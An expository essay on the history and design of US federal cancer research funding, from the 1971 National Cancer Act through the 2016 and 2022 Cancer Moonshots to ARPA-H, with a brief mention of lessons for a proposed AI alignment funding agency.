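# The Cancer Moonshots of 2016 and 2022 and the founding of ARPA-H

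## The war on cancer, the two Moonshots and ARPA-H in outline

The Cancer Moonshot is the name of two US government campaigns against cancer. President Barack Obama announced the first in January 2016 and put Vice President Joe Biden in charge of it. Biden relaunched it as president in February 2022. A month later, Congress approved the first funding for the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which was to fund risky medical research in the way DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funds military technology. All three trace back to the National Cancer Act of 1971, which opened President Richard Nixon's "war on cancer".

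### Who does what in US medical research

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), part of the cabinet-level Department of Health and Human Services, is the main federal funder of medical research. Its 27 institutes and centers include the National Cancer Institute (NCI), which runs its own laboratories and funds work at universities and hospitals across the country. The president appoints the directors of both NIH and NCI, proposes a budget each year, and can press departments to work together, but only Congress can provide the money.

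Congress normally passes two laws before an agency spends money. The first, an authorization, sets up an agency or program and defines its powers. It may also name an amount for the budget, but it provides no funds. The second, an appropriation, provides the funds, usually for a fixed period. The House and Senate set this order in their own rules (Saturno 2023, *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*). The Constitution requires only that a law approve the spending, so Congress can appropriate money for a purpose it has never authorized, and the agency may then spend it.

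The difference matters for steady research funding because Congress can appropriate less than it authorizes. The 1971 Act, reproduced on NCI's page *National Cancer Act of 1971*, authorized $400 million for the main cancer program in the year to June 1972. In his signing statement, *Statement About the National Cancer Act of 1971*, Nixon (1971) put the program's actual operating level for that year at $337.5 million. For ARPA-H, the appropriation came first, nine months before the authorization.

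### How NIH selects a grant

Most NIH money reaches scientists through peer review, in which panels of outside scientists score projects that other researchers have proposed. NIH's *The Peer Review Process* describes two rounds of review, one for scientific merit and one for relevance to the institute's mission.

When a researcher submits an application, NIH's Center for Scientific Review passes it to a committee of scientists, three of whom write critiques. For applications received since late January 2025, reviewers give one score for the importance of the research and another for its rigor and feasibility, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *NIH revises grant review process to improve focus on scientific merit*. They also judge, without scoring, whether the team has enough expertise and resources. The committee then meets to discuss the stronger applications and gives each an overall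 impact score.

About half of all applications normally get that discussion. NIH lowered the share to 30 to 35 percent after a lapse in government funding in 2025 forced it to miss many review meetings. It already had more than 35,000 applications in hand when *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) extended the measure to the round due for decision in January 2027. Applications that the committee places in the middle third can still win funding without discussion.

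In the second round, the institute's advisory council, made up of outside scientists and sometimes members of the public, considers which applications would further the institute's priorities. The council can only make recommendations, and the institute's director makes the final decision (NIH Center for Scientific Review, 2022). Even under peer review, then, one official decides, though from applications that others have already ranked.

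That arrangement is under political pressure. In September 2026 the White House was drafting an executive order to create an outside committee that could veto NIH awards at odds with the president's agenda, according to a New York Times report quoted in *White House Moves to Take Control of NIH Grants* (Goddard, 2026). Roll Call's *Lawmakers bristle at Trump effort for tighter control of NIH* (2026) reported that members of Congress objected.

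### From the 1971 Act to ARPA-H

The 1971 Act began as a lobbying campaign. Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who had long experience winning money for medical research, had lost patience with the leaders of NIH and wanted a separate national effort on cancer. At her suggestion, Senator Ralph Yarborough persuaded the Senate in 1970 to set up a Panel of Consultants, chaired by the investment banker Benno Schmidt. Half its members were scientists and doctors, and half were laypeople. That summer both houses of Congress unanimously adopted a resolution calling for the conquest of cancer by 1976, the country's 200th birthday.

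The panel's most controversial proposal was to take cancer research out of NIH and give it to a new National Cancer Authority. Rettig's *Cancer Crusade*, a history of the Act, recounts that only five members spoke for the idea when the panel asked for their views in September 1970. Schmidt persuaded the scientists over the following weeks, and in October the panel accepted his draft.

Nixon took up the cause in January 1971 and asked Congress for an extra $100 million, but he wanted the work to stay inside NIH. His officials feared that a separate cancer agency would lead to demands for agencies for heart disease and then other illnesses, until NIH fell apart. TIME's *The Politics of Cancer*, written while the bill was before the Senate, also quoted James Shannon, a former NIH director, who argued that nobody could balance medical research sensibly once a special authority had charge of a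 single disease.

The law that Nixon signed on December 23, 1971 was a compromise. NCI stayed in NIH, and its director still reported to the NIH director on most matters. But the president would now appoint the NCI director and receive the institute's budget request directly; the health secretary and the NIH director could comment on the request but not change it. A three-member President's Cancer Panel would monitor the program and report any delay to the White House. A new National Cancer Advisory Board, which included scientists and laypeople, would advise on plans. The Act also preserved peer review by requiring NCI to use NIH's existing review groups "to the maximum extent possible", though NCI could set up others where needed.

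NCI expanded and directed cancer research through the 1970s under the National Cancer Act of 1971. Critics complained that this approach promised a cure too soon and favored applied projects over basic research.

In 2016 Obama announced the first Moonshot in his State of the Union address. Biden chaired a task force on what federal agencies, companies and charities could contribute. The National Cancer Institute (NCI) relied for scientific priorities on a Blue Ribbon Panel of 28 experts, a working group of the advisory board that the 1971 Act had created. The panel recommended ten lines of work, including a network of clinical trials for immunotherapy (treatment that turns the patient's immune system against a tumor) and a national system for sharing cancer data. The aim was "a decade's worth of progress against cancer in five years", according to the institute's *NCI embraces scientific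 road map to achieve Cancer Moonshot goals* (2016). Congress backed the plan at the end of 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act, which provided for $1.8 billion over seven years.

The White House announced the second Moonshot in February 2022 in *Biden-Harris Administration Sets Goal of Reducing Cancer Death Rate*. It promised to cut the age-adjusted cancer death rate by at least half in 25 years and to improve the experience of patients and their families. The age-adjusted rate counts deaths per 100,000 people as if the population's mix of ages had not changed. Biden appointed a White House coordinator and formed a "Cancer Cabinet" that included departments outside medicine, such as Energy and Agriculture. The announcement did not specify a new sum for research.

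ARPA-H was a separate project, with cancer as one target among several. The Biden administration had proposed it in 2021, and its design differs from that of the programs described so far. Under the ARPA model, a small agency hires experts as program managers for limited terms. Each manager designs a research program, picks the teams to carry it out and can stop their funding. The argument for this model is that peer review may pass over the boldest ideas because committee members have to agree. *Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H)*, an overview written for Congress, says only that "some evidence" supports this view (Sekar and Gallo, 2023).

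Congress appropriated $1 billion for ARPA-H in March 2022 and established the agency in permanent law that December, exempting it from NIH's peer review requirements. In between, the House and the Senate argued over whether it should belong to NIH, much as their predecessors had argued over the National Cancer Authority. They settled on a similar compromise, under which ARPA-H is part of NIH but its director reports to the health secretary.

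### The comparison with Apollo

Since Apollo 11 reached the moon in 1969, "moonshot" has come to mean a bold attempt at something that looks impossible (Casadevall and Fang, 2016, *Moonshot Science*). Solomon Garb, a physician whose 1968 book helped to shape Lasker's campaign, drew more specific lessons about administration from the space program. He argued that money could buy scientific talent, that an agency reporting directly to the president had great advantages over one deep within a department, and that a clearly defined goal helped everyone in the agency.

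In December 1969 a committee that Garb co-chaired bought a full page of the New York Times to tell Nixon that he could cure cancer. The advertisement quoted Sidney Farber, a former president of the American Cancer Society: "We are so close to a cure for cancer." Farber said that only the will, the money and the kind of planning that had put a man on the moon were missing. Nixon borrowed the comparison thirteen months later, when he called for the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon".

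Many scientists thought the comparison wrong, and some said so at the time. Apollo's engineers had an enormous task, but they knew the physics of spaceflight before they began. Nobody understood cancer, a family of more than 200 distinct diseases, that well. Sol Spiegelman, a researcher at Columbia University, told TIME that trying to cure it then could be like planning a moon landing without knowing Newton's laws. Craig Thompson, head of the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer center in New York, made the same point about the newer Moonshot in the center's *Mission Possible?*. NASA already knew the physics, he said, but cancer researchers still lack some of the basic science they need to engineer a solution.

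Casadevall and Fang generalize this objection, arguing that large research campaigns succeed when the underlying science is already sound. Physicists understood nuclear fission by the late 1930s, before the Manhattan Project set out to build a bomb. AIDS was an unknown disease when doctors encountered it in 1981, but decades of work on retroviruses allowed scientists to identify HIV by 1983 and offer a first drug in 1987. Nixon's campaign had no such scientific base and produced no cure in the 1970s.

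The rule is plausible but easier to apply in hindsight. Casadevall and Fang knew how each of their cases had ended, and they give no test for how much understanding is enough. They answered "Perhaps" to the question of whether cancer research was ready for a moonshot in 2016.

They still supported the Moonshot, because a campaign that misses its target can have other benefits. Their examples include the weather satellites that came out of the space program and the fast gene sequencing that followed the human genome project. Thompson likewise prefers to see the 1971 Act as a long-term investment, and points out that within ten years of its signing Harold Varmus and Michael Bishop had found the first cancer-causing genes in human cells. This is good evidence that funding cancer research produced valuable knowledge, but weaker evidence for moonshots, since the same money might have produced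 as much without a promise of victory.

The people who launched the war on cancer in 1971 were more cautious than their slogans implied. In his signing statement, Nixon called biomedical research "a notoriously uncertain enterprise" and said nobody could predict its rate of progress. Schmidt recalled in 1995 that he had thought basic research had to come before any hope of a cure, although by then he had good reason to remember it that way. The public still heard a promise of a cure, and many scientists heard the same promise and opposed the bill.

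The same difficulty arises in AI alignment, the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Developers train these systems on examples and rewards rather than writing out their goals, so a system may learn a goal its makers never wanted. An alignment agency, a proposed public body that would fund this research, would have to decide how firmly to direct work whose underlying science is unsettled, as Congress did for cancer in 1971. The US experience with cancer therefore raises the questions of whether ARPA-H fixes the flaws of the 1971 approach and what the answer implies for the design of an alignment agency.

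## What critics found wrong with the 1971 approach

Over the next four decades, critics made six main complaints about the 1971 approach. Two of them conflict, because critics blamed NCI officials for having too much freedom in awarding money but also blamed the review committees that limit that freedom.

### What the Act changed

*The National Cancer Act of 1971* let NCI send its budget request straight to the president and receive its money directly from the president and the White House budget office. The president chose NCI's director, all three members of the President's Cancer Panel and 18 of the 23 members of the National Cancer Advisory Board. The panel had to meet at least twelve times a year, and the board could investigate any part of the program. The director could set up 15 new cancer centers and, after scientific review, approve grants of up to $35,000 without waiting for the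 board. He could also sign "other transactions", flexible agreements that are not grants, cooperative agreements or standard procurement contracts.

NCI's appropriation rose from $233 million in fiscal 1971 to $815 million in fiscal 1977, according to *Cancer Crusade*. By 1976 the institute received more than a third of the money for NIH's research institutes and divisions, up from a fifth in 1971.

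Benno Schmidt, the first chairman of the President's Cancer Panel, soon went from monitoring the program to running it in practice. In 1972, acting for the advisory board, he dismissed NCI's director, Carl Baker, and replaced him with Frank Rauscher, a virologist. A former board member said two years later that Schmidt was the head of the program and Rauscher its executive director.

### A cure by 1976

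The 1976 date for a cure came from a congressional resolution of 1970, but later writers often blame Nixon for promising a cure within five years, as *Tumor Cell Communications as Promising Supramolecular Targets for Cancer Chemotherapy* (2024) does. *Cell Fusion in the War on Cancer* quotes Nixon's request in January 1971 for money to launch "an intensive campaign to find a cure for cancer". The Act set no deadline, and Congress wrote only that new scientific leads "may significantly advance the time" when doctors could prevent and treat cancer better.

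The best evidence against the deadline came from Schmidt himself, who wrote in his 1977 report to the president that "we are, in truth, profoundly ignorant about the real nature of cancer" and that nobody could put a date or a price on its conquest. Rettig compared this report with the language of 1971 and asked whether the campaigners had politely deceived the public or had failed to see the difficulty themselves, but he did not decide between the two. Donald Kennedy, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration, later called the war on cancer "A Medical Vietnam".

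The promise did help win funding. *How vision and leadership shaped the U.S. National Cancer Institute's 50-year journey* (2020) credits the language of war, which hinted at victory, with mobilizing support for the Act.

### Money ahead of knowledge

Scientists objected in 1971 that money could not make up for gaps in biological knowledge. According to Rettig, they relied on anecdotes and never examined in detail the campaigners' claim that recent discoveries had created a special opportunity.

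NCI's attempt to plan the research supports their view. Baker began the planning before the Act passed. About 250 scientists in 40 panels spent four months describing projects that might lead to the control of cancer, and their work filled seven volumes. The plan helped NCI explain itself to Congress, but NCI's managers hardly used it from day to day. By 1977 Schmidt saw almost no value in it for running the program. Such a plan works only if scientists already know roughly which steps lead to the goal.

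Critics also feared for the funding of the rest of biology. Between 1971 and 1976 the budget of the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, the part of NIH most closely identified with basic research, rose from $160 million to $187 million, a cut after inflation. "Cancer research cannot flourish in the midst of a biological desert," one critic warned in 1974 in The Cancer Letter, a cancer policy newsletter. The President's Cancer Panel expressed concern that same year about the other institutes' stagnating budgets, according to its anniversary history, *50th anniversary national cancer act*.

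NCI's separate budget made the imbalance hard to correct. No official between the institute and the White House budget office had the power to weigh cancer against other diseases, much as former NIH director James Shannon had predicted in 1971. The Senate declined to change the arrangement in 1976.

Schmidt replied that NCI was spending more on basic research too, and the campaigners denied that the increases for cancer had taken money from other fields. Nobody can know what Congress would have given the other institutes without the Act, but the budgets show that funding for basic biology fell behind as funding for cancer research grew.

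### Contracts for insiders

NCI paid for research through contracts as well as grants. A grant supports a project a scientist proposed, whereas under a contract the institute decides what work it wants and pays someone to do it. NCI's strongest contract program, which began in 1964, studied viruses as a possible cause of cancer. Scientists inside and outside NCI complained about how it was run.

In March 1973 the advisory board asked a committee led by Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University to review the program. The committee reported a year later, and The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* covered the report in detail. In one year the program had spent $42 million on 131 contracts, about $320,000 each. Outside the program, NCI gave $7 million in grants to 100 virus research projects. The committee accepted the total but objected to one program controlling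 so much of it while supporting only a small fraction of the relevant scientists.

Members of the working groups that reviewed contracts generally held well-funded contracts themselves, and new members tended to become contractors too. Until June 1973, contractors often sat on the panel that reviewed their work. NCI staff wrote contracts that paid outside laboratories to support the staff's own research. Renewal was almost automatic, and the committee thought this partly explained the poor quality of some results.

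To remedy this, the committee recommended opening the program to competition by ending every existing contract within three years and inviting proposals from anyone. It also recommended that more than half the members of each working group come from outside NCI, that most of the first new members be scientists with no part in the program, and that nobody overrule a group without giving reasons.

The advisory board appointed a subcommittee to follow up, and in June 1975 it broadly approved the changes NCI had made. NCI also tightened its review of other contracts. Rauscher assured scientists that the balance between grants and contracts had moved from 50-50 in 1972 to 55-45 in 1974.

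Of the six complaints, this one has the strongest evidence, because the program's own advisory board commissioned the inquiry and NCI changed its procedures in response. But it applies to only one program, which began before the Act.

### Committees that play safe

By the 1990s critics were criticizing peer review itself. In 1997 Robert Cook-Deegan, a science policy researcher, argued in *Does NIH Need a DARPA?* that the worst danger of peer review was conservatism, "the safe squeezing out the novel".

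Cook-Deegan's main example came from genetics. In 1981 Leroy Hood's group at Caltech asked NIH and the National Science Foundation for money to automate the reading of DNA. Both refused, and the Weingart Institute paid for the early work, which led to the machine that dominated the market by 1997. When NIH held a competition for large-scale sequencing in 1989, it rejected automated projects from Hood and from Craig Venter in favor of graduate students using ten-year-old technology. Venter's private institute sequenced the entire genomes of three microorganisms while the students had yet to finish one bacterium. Cook-Deegan objected that the reviewers had bet on the old technology, though he accepted that any funder will lose some bets.

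Gina Kolata made a similar case about cancer in the New York Times in June 2009. Richard Klausner, a former NCI director, told her that everyone he spoke to about the grant system agreed it was not working. Robert Young, chancellor of the Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, said the grants "are only likely to produce incremental progress" (quoted in Science 2.0, *cancer research grants and topology funding*). One funded project studied whether people who really like food have trouble following diets (Harris 2009, *Cancer and scientific risk-taking*). Kolata's article helped prompt a US Senate hearing about a week later.

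Kolata also explained that tight budgets make the problem worse. Researchers who need a grant to keep their laboratory, and sometimes their job, propose cautious projects, and committees with little money avoid speculative ones.

Klausner and Young knew the system from the inside, but testimony and striking cases cannot show how often reviewers reject good but risky work. Economists have since tried to answer that question with data.

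### Two complaints that pull apart

Critics of the contracts and critics of peer review proposed opposite remedies. Zinder's committee wanted outside scientists to restrain NCI's officials, whereas Cook-Deegan wanted one or two NIH institutes to hire "rising stars" and let them fund research without waiting for outside scientists to agree.

In the 1970s, Rauscher told the President's Cancer Panel that NCI needed at least 12 months to fund a new lead through a contract and nine through a grant, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Needs To Move Quicker On Funding Hot New Leads, Rauscher Says*. Contracts gave officials more control but took longer. In 1978 the geneticist Joshua Lederberg asked NCI for the review of the virus program and added a postscript about the limits of peer review, quoting reviewers' comments on his own grant application. Upton (1978), replying as NCI's director, enclosed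 the review and advised him to consider all of the reviewers' comments if he reapplied.

ARPA-H's design is consistent with Cook-Deegan's position, since its program managers choose projects without NIH's peer review. Sekar and Gallo explain that the law also exempts them from review by NIH's advisory councils. This addresses the complaint about timid committees, but it also lets insiders make large awards without the approval of independent scientists, a condition that contributed to the virus program's problems. Flexible legal powers don't protect against such problems either, since NCI's director already had the authority to sign other transactions in 1971.

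In the virus program, the people who judged contracts also benefited from them, and the contracts rarely ended. By contrast, Cook-Deegan writes that DARPA managers typically leave within four years, answer to the director in quarterly reviews, and work for an agency that is ruthless about ending weak programs. These practices make it harder for a program to continue out of habit. They do less to prevent conflicts of interest, because an expert hired from a small field is likely to know the people who apply for money and may want to work with them again.

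### Prevention and delivery

Congress had worried about the delivery of care from the start. According to the National Cancer Institute, the committee behind the Act was "very disturbed" to find that dedicated money for cancer control had stopped after fiscal 1970. Cancer control means bringing proven methods of prevention, diagnosis and treatment into general use. The Act authorized $30 million for it in fiscal 1973, but the revived program began that year with $5 million. It received $34 million the next year, when the institute's total appropriation was $527 million.

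The new cancer centers disappointed too. They were supposed to demonstrate the latest methods to doctors in their regions. *Cancer Crusade* cites a 1976 report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, which found that the centers had not become focal points for this work.

On prevention, NCI paid little attention to its program on cancer-causing chemicals until 1974. Umberto Saffiotti, who had led it since 1968, resigned in 1976 and complained that he had too few staff; his superiors blamed his management. The White House also did little about tobacco. In November 1973 the advisory board passed a resolution that named cigarettes as a prime factor in the rise of lung cancer and asked for publicity. The Cancer Letter reported that, four months later, the White House had lost or overlooked it.

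The statistician John Bailar made the best-known version of this complaint. *Progress Against Cancer?* (Bailar and Smith, 1986) called 35 years of work centered on treatment "a qualified failure" and urged a shift toward prevention. *Cancer Undefeated* (Bailar and Gornik, 1997) repeated the advice with newer data.

In reply to the 1986 article, Ezra Greenspan, a New York cancer specialist, argued that better treatments existed but doctors were not using them. In a 1985 survey of 634 specialists, fewer than 35 percent gave the more aggressive drug combinations to premenopausal women with breast cancer. Greenspan meant to defend treatment research, but his argument strengthens the complaint about delivery.

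The case for moving money to prevention is weaker. Bailar suggested in 1997 that prevention should receive two-thirds of NCI's budget, then told The Cancer Letter that this was a "rubber number". Bailar and Gornik also conceded that researchers did not yet know how to prevent most cancers. Smoking was the main exception, but it was already known to cause cancer, and much of the remedy came from cigarette taxes and changing social habits rather than from NCI's laboratories.

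### No agreed measure of success

The Act required annual reports on progress but did not define progress. In 1975, Rauscher described the goal as reducing "cancer incidence, morbidity, and mortality", a statement reproduced in The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective* (2021). These three measures can move in different directions, and he did not say which mattered most.

NCI often cited five-year survival, the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. That figure can improve without anyone living longer. If screening finds harmless growths that look like cancer under a microscope, doctors count more patients and more survivors while the number of deaths stays the same. Bailar and Smith therefore preferred the age-adjusted death rate for all cancers combined. They warned that a careful choice of measures could give "any impression from overwhelming success against cancer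 to disaster". For instance, the death rate had risen 8 percent since 1950, but with lung cancer excluded it had fallen 13 percent.

NCI set a goal of halving the death rate by 2000 but judged its past work by survival. The Senate asked it to convene a committee on how to measure progress. In 1990 the committee recommended looking at direct measures such as deaths and survival, early signs such as a drop in smoking, and advances in knowledge. The list was sensible but left much room for argument. In 1997 Bailar and Gornik put the recent fall in the death rate at 1 percent, while NCI had calculated 2.6 percent, according to the National Cancer Institute (1997).

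Politics helps explain why the question stayed open. In 1977, Rettig called for a full review of the program after its first decade, but he doubted that Congress would want one, since its members gained from supporting the campaign and risked trouble by criticizing it.

### What the critics leave out

Defenders of the Act point to the treatments that came later. *Genome Chaos, Information Creation, and Cancer Emergence* (2021) credits the Act with greatly promoting basic research and lists the leukemia drug imatinib, a vaccine that prevents cervical cancer, and immunotherapy among the successes since then. Scheffler and Aviles (2022), in *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory*, connect even the virus program to a valuable result, the idea that certain genes can drive cancer. Bailar and Gornik agreed that better treatment had greatly improved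 the outlook for children and young adults with cancer, though they found its effect on total deaths disappointing.

Defenders also say that Bailar judged too early. A letter replying to the 1986 article pointed out that many people who died of cancer in 1982 were diagnosed between 1972 and 1975, before the new program could have done much for them. Better treatments take years to lower the death rate, so the 1986 figures were a poor test of research funded after 1971.

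Some of the complaints depend more on hindsight than others. In 1971 nobody could know that treatment research would disappoint for so long, or which line of basic research would produce results. But Shannon warned about priorities before the Act passed, the advisory board pointed to cigarettes in 1973, and Zinder's committee described the conflicts of interest while the contracts were still running.

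## How the 2016 Moonshot chose and funded its research

The Blue Ribbon Panel produced the scientific plan for the first Moonshot. Its 28 members included cancer researchers, doctors, patient advocates, and people from companies and government agencies. The panel formed in April 2016 and delivered its report in early September. Its co-chairs were Tyler Jacks, director of MIT's cancer institute; Elizabeth Jaffee, deputy director of the Johns Hopkins cancer center; and Dinah Singer, NCI's acting deputy director. The panel only had to find work that extra money could speed up, a narrower task than NCI's attempt in the early 1970s to plan the whole route to controlling cancer.

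### From 1,600 ideas to ten recommendations

The panel set up seven working groups. Six covered clinical trials, data sharing, immunology, children's cancers, prevention and early detection, and tumor evolution. The seventh covered implementation science, which studies how to bring proven methods into everyday use. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Moonshot Blue Ribbon Panel Report 2016* (2016), the groups met weekly to discuss where their fields stood, where they needed to be in one to five years, and what success would look like. The panel asked each group to identify two or three major opportunities.

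It also invited ideas from outside through a website, by email and at large cancer meetings. More than 1,600 ideas came in, and the leaders of the relevant groups received them weekly. The panel approved all 13 of the groups' final proposals and combined those that overlapped, leaving ten. The groups therefore did most of the selection, and the final list follows the panel's seven original topics.

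The panel favored research that could reach patients soonest, whether in laboratories, clinics or whole populations. This suited a five-year goal but gave low priority to basic research with no foreseeable use. That was a smaller risk than it would have been in 1971, because the preference applied only to the extra money and NCI's ordinary grants continued.

Some obstacles to progress were not scientific, such as insurance coverage, patient privacy and weak incentives to develop drugs for children. The panel passed these to Biden's task force.

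When the National Cancer Advisory Board discussed the report on September 7, several members questioned how the panel had set its priorities. The Cancer Letter's *NCI's Moonshot Advisory Panel Identifies Ten Opportunities in Cancer Research* recorded the debate. Electra Paskett of Ohio State University wanted the report to tell the public how many cancer cases the work could affect. Mack Roach of the University of California, San Francisco, wanted racial disparities at the top of the list. He argued that the easiest gains were among people dying from causes doctors already understood.

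Roach was in effect applying the panel's own rule, because delivering known treatments to people who lack them may be the fastest way to help patients. Greg Simon, who ran the White House task force, replied that access to care was a matter for the task force. The board accepted the report, with Roach abstaining. Most of the ten recommendations in the final version mention minority or underserved patients, but none is devoted to them.

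### What the panel recommended

Four of the panel's recommendations aimed to improve the understanding of tumors. The panel wanted researchers to find out why drugs stop working and how certain faulty proteins drive children's cancers. It also proposed mapping tumors as they develop and doing new analysis of stored samples from patients whose outcomes were already known.

On treatment, the panel called for a network to study why immunotherapy works for some tumors and fails for others, in both adults and children. NCI responded with several programs. The main one for adults covers preclinical research, which comes before trials in patients, according to *Cancer Moonshot Immuno-Oncology Translational Network (IOTN)*. Some of the money therefore went to early-stage research, despite a rule that favored quick results.

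Two recommendations dealt with prevention and care. One was to track and relieve the symptoms that patients report during and after treatment. The other was to expand the use of methods known to prevent cancer or catch it early, including colorectal screening, help quitting smoking, and vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer.

The remaining three would supply tools: a network through which patients could have their tumors analyzed and register for trials, a national system for sharing data, and new technologies, such as an implantable device that tests tiny doses of drugs inside a patient's tumor.

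Few of these ideas were new. The co-chairs wrote that some built on proven strategies and others were projects researchers had already thought of but lacked the money or technology to carry out.

### Seven years of money

The panel finished its list before anyone had agreed to pay for it. The White House had requested $680 million in 2017 funding for the Moonshot (Akpan, 2016, *Cancer 'moonshot' panel releases blueprint, but lacks guarantees on funding*). Neither the House nor the Senate put any Moonshot money in its spending bill (The Cancer Letter, 2016, *No Moonshot Funds in House & Senate FY17 Appropriations Bills*). Douglas Lowy, NCI's acting director, said that without new funds the institute could carry out only a small part of the plan, perhaps as pilot projects.

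The 21st Century Cures Act authorized $1.8 billion for the Moonshot in December 2016. Congress still had to appropriate the money each year, and it provided the full amount every time. The yearly figures below come from the National Cancer Institute's *Budget Fact Book for Fiscal Year 2024*.

| Fiscal year | Moonshot money | NCI budget, including Moonshot | Moonshot share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $300 million | $5.69 billion | 5.3% |
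| 2018 | $300 million | $5.96 billion | 5.0% |
| 2019 | $400 million | $6.14 billion | 6.5% |
| 2020 | $195 million | $6.44 billion | 3.0% |
| 2021 | $195 million | $6.56 billion | 3.0% |
| 2022 | $194 million | $6.91 billion | 2.8% |
| 2023 | $216 million | $7.32 billion | 3.0% |
| Total | $1.8 billion | $45.03 billion | 4.0% |

The Moonshot was thus a modest addition to NCI's work. In June 2016, Ezekiel Emanuel, a health policy scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, had correctly said that "there's not that much money in the moonshot" and predicted that it would therefore have little impact.

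Judy Garber of Harvard Medical School told the advisory board that if the Moonshot money did not add to NCI's budget, it could reduce funding for the institute's other research. Excluding the Moonshot money, NCI's appropriation still rose from $5.2 billion in 2016 to $7.1 billion in 2023, before adjusting for inflation, though nobody can know what Congress would have provided without the Moonshot. This increase was far larger than the Moonshot's own funding, which also makes the Moonshot's effects harder to isolate.

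By the end of September 2017, less than ten months after the Act passed, NCI had committed $276.7 million of the first year's $300 million, according to its *Budget Fact Book for Fiscal Year 2017*. In the 1970s, NCI's director had said that funding a single new lead through a grant took at least nine months. About 45 percent of the money committed in 2017 went through contracts, compared with 16 percent for NCI as a whole.

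NCI later committed Moonshot money more slowly. In 2023 it received $216 million for the program but committed only $124.4 million, including money left over from earlier years. It committed another $117.9 million of leftover funds in 2024.

The panel chose the topics, and NCI set their relative priority through its spending. In 2017 new technologies received $62.9 million and fusion oncoproteins, the faulty proteins behind many children's cancers, received $1.7 million. The study of stored samples received $12.9 million that year, $55 in 2020, and nothing in 2023 or 2024. Max Wicha of the University of Michigan had warned the advisory board that this study would take resources from more useful work. The project may have needed most of its money at the start, and researchers can now use its data, so the drop in funding doesn't prove him right.

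### Fusion oncoproteins in children's cancers

Many children's cancers begin when chromosomes break and rejoin in the wrong place, combining parts of two genes. The cell then makes a fused protein that drives the cancer. Because these tumors often have few other genetic faults, the fused protein is an attractive target for drugs. But in 2016, few drugs could attack such proteins, and researchers had few good laboratory models of the diseases.

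The panel proposed that laboratories work together to build those models, learn how each common fusion protein acts, find what the tumor cells depend on, and screen chemicals for possible drugs. NCI created a consortium to do this. By 2021 its members had developed several new models of these rare cancers, according to *The Cancer Moonshot*, a midpoint review by NCI's director, Sharpless, and one of the panel's co-chairs, Singer.

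In a 2024 presentation, *Cancer Moonshot Update*, Rathmell, a later NCI director, highlighted three discoveries about sarcomas. Researchers worked out how the fusion protein in synovial sarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer, finds its targets in the cell. They also identified a new role for part of the fusion protein in Ewing sarcoma, which mostly affects bone. Finally, they found that interfering with a protein called TRIM8 can make Ewing sarcoma cells build up so much of their own fusion protein that the cells die, which suggests a possible treatment.

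All three are laboratory findings, and none is yet a treatment. They address the first half of the panel's plan, understanding the proteins, better than the second half, finding drugs against them. But NCI committed only about $4.9 million to this recommendation in 2017, 2020, 2023 and 2024 combined, or 0.7 percent of all the Moonshot money it committed in those years. Three useful discoveries seem a fair return on that sum. The small share is harder to explain, given that the recommendation concerned diseases that kill children.

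### Colorectal screening and Lynch syndrome

In its most specific forecast, the panel estimated that wider HPV vaccination, more colorectal screening and less smoking would prevent more than 300,000 cancer deaths a year, about half the national total. About one in three adults aged 50 to 75 was not getting regular colorectal screening.

Prevention received much more money than the fusion proteins. NCI committed $28.2 million to it in 2017 and $55.4 million in 2020, a third of that year's Moonshot spending. Part of this paid for ACCSIS, a program that tests ways to get more people screened for colorectal cancer and to make sure those with worrying results see a doctor. It concentrates on rural areas and on racial and ethnic minorities, which partly addresses Roach's objection.

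NCI's reviews do not establish whether the program worked. Sharpless and Singer explain its purpose and Rathmell lists it among the Moonshot's activities, but neither review compares screening rates before and after the program. Rathmell cites an estimate that prevention and screening have averted 4.7 million deaths from five cancers. The Moonshot can account for little of that total, which is close to the number of people who die of any cancer in the US over eight years.

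The panel also proposed a national project on Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of colorectal, endometrial and other cancers. About a million Americans have it, but in 2016 fewer than 5 percent of them knew. Under the plan, hospitals would test everyone diagnosed with colorectal or endometrial cancer for signs of the syndrome, confirm likely cases by genetic sequencing, and offer tests to close relatives. Those who carried the mutation could then have earlier and more frequent cancer screening.

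The National Cancer Institute (NCI) later funded research on finding and caring for people with inherited cancer syndromes. NCI's current summary, *The Cancer Moonshot*, lists hereditary cancers among the accomplishments but gives no count of people tested or of carriers who learned their status. Repeating the 2016 estimate would have been a simple way to check progress.

The Moonshot put substantial funding into prevention, which critics said the 1971 approach had neglected. It did less to address their complaint that nobody had agreed on how to measure success.

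### A decade of progress in five years

Testing the Moonshot's main goal would have required choosing a measure of progress in 2016, estimating how fast it would have improved without the Moonshot, and checking the result five years later. NCI's reviews contain no such test. The timetable was also unclear, because Congress spread the money for a five-year goal over seven years.

The Moonshot's progress might have been tested against the age-adjusted death rate. *Opportunities for achieving the cancer moonshot goal of a 50% reduction* calculates that the rate fell by 1.4 percent a year from 2000 to 2015. Ten years at that pace would lower it by about 13 percent. Achieving the same decline in five years would require a fall of about 2.8 percent a year. From 2016 to 2019, the rate fell by 2.3 percent a year, which was faster than before but short of that target.

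Even a decline of 2.8 percent would not have been evidence that the Moonshot worked. Much of the improvement came from lung cancer, where deaths began to fall rapidly in 2014, before the Moonshot existed. New treatments also take years to affect the death rate, as Bailar's critics pointed out in the 1980s, so research that began in 2017 could hardly have changed deaths by 2019.

Earlier signs of progress would have been a fairer test. Akpan described the aim as fitting ten years of research into five. NCI could have checked this by measuring how long discoveries took to reach clinical trials. The panel's report also gave several baselines for measuring progress. For instance, only 40 percent of girls and 22 percent of boys had received the recommended three doses of HPV vaccine, and only 5 percent of cancer patients joined clinical trials.

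NCI judged the program by broader aims instead. Sharpless and Singer named three goals: faster discovery, more collaboration and better data sharing. Singer (2021) gave almost the same list in *Cancer Moonshot 2017-2023*. These aims are sensible, but they include no quantity or date, so almost any active research program could be said to have advanced them.

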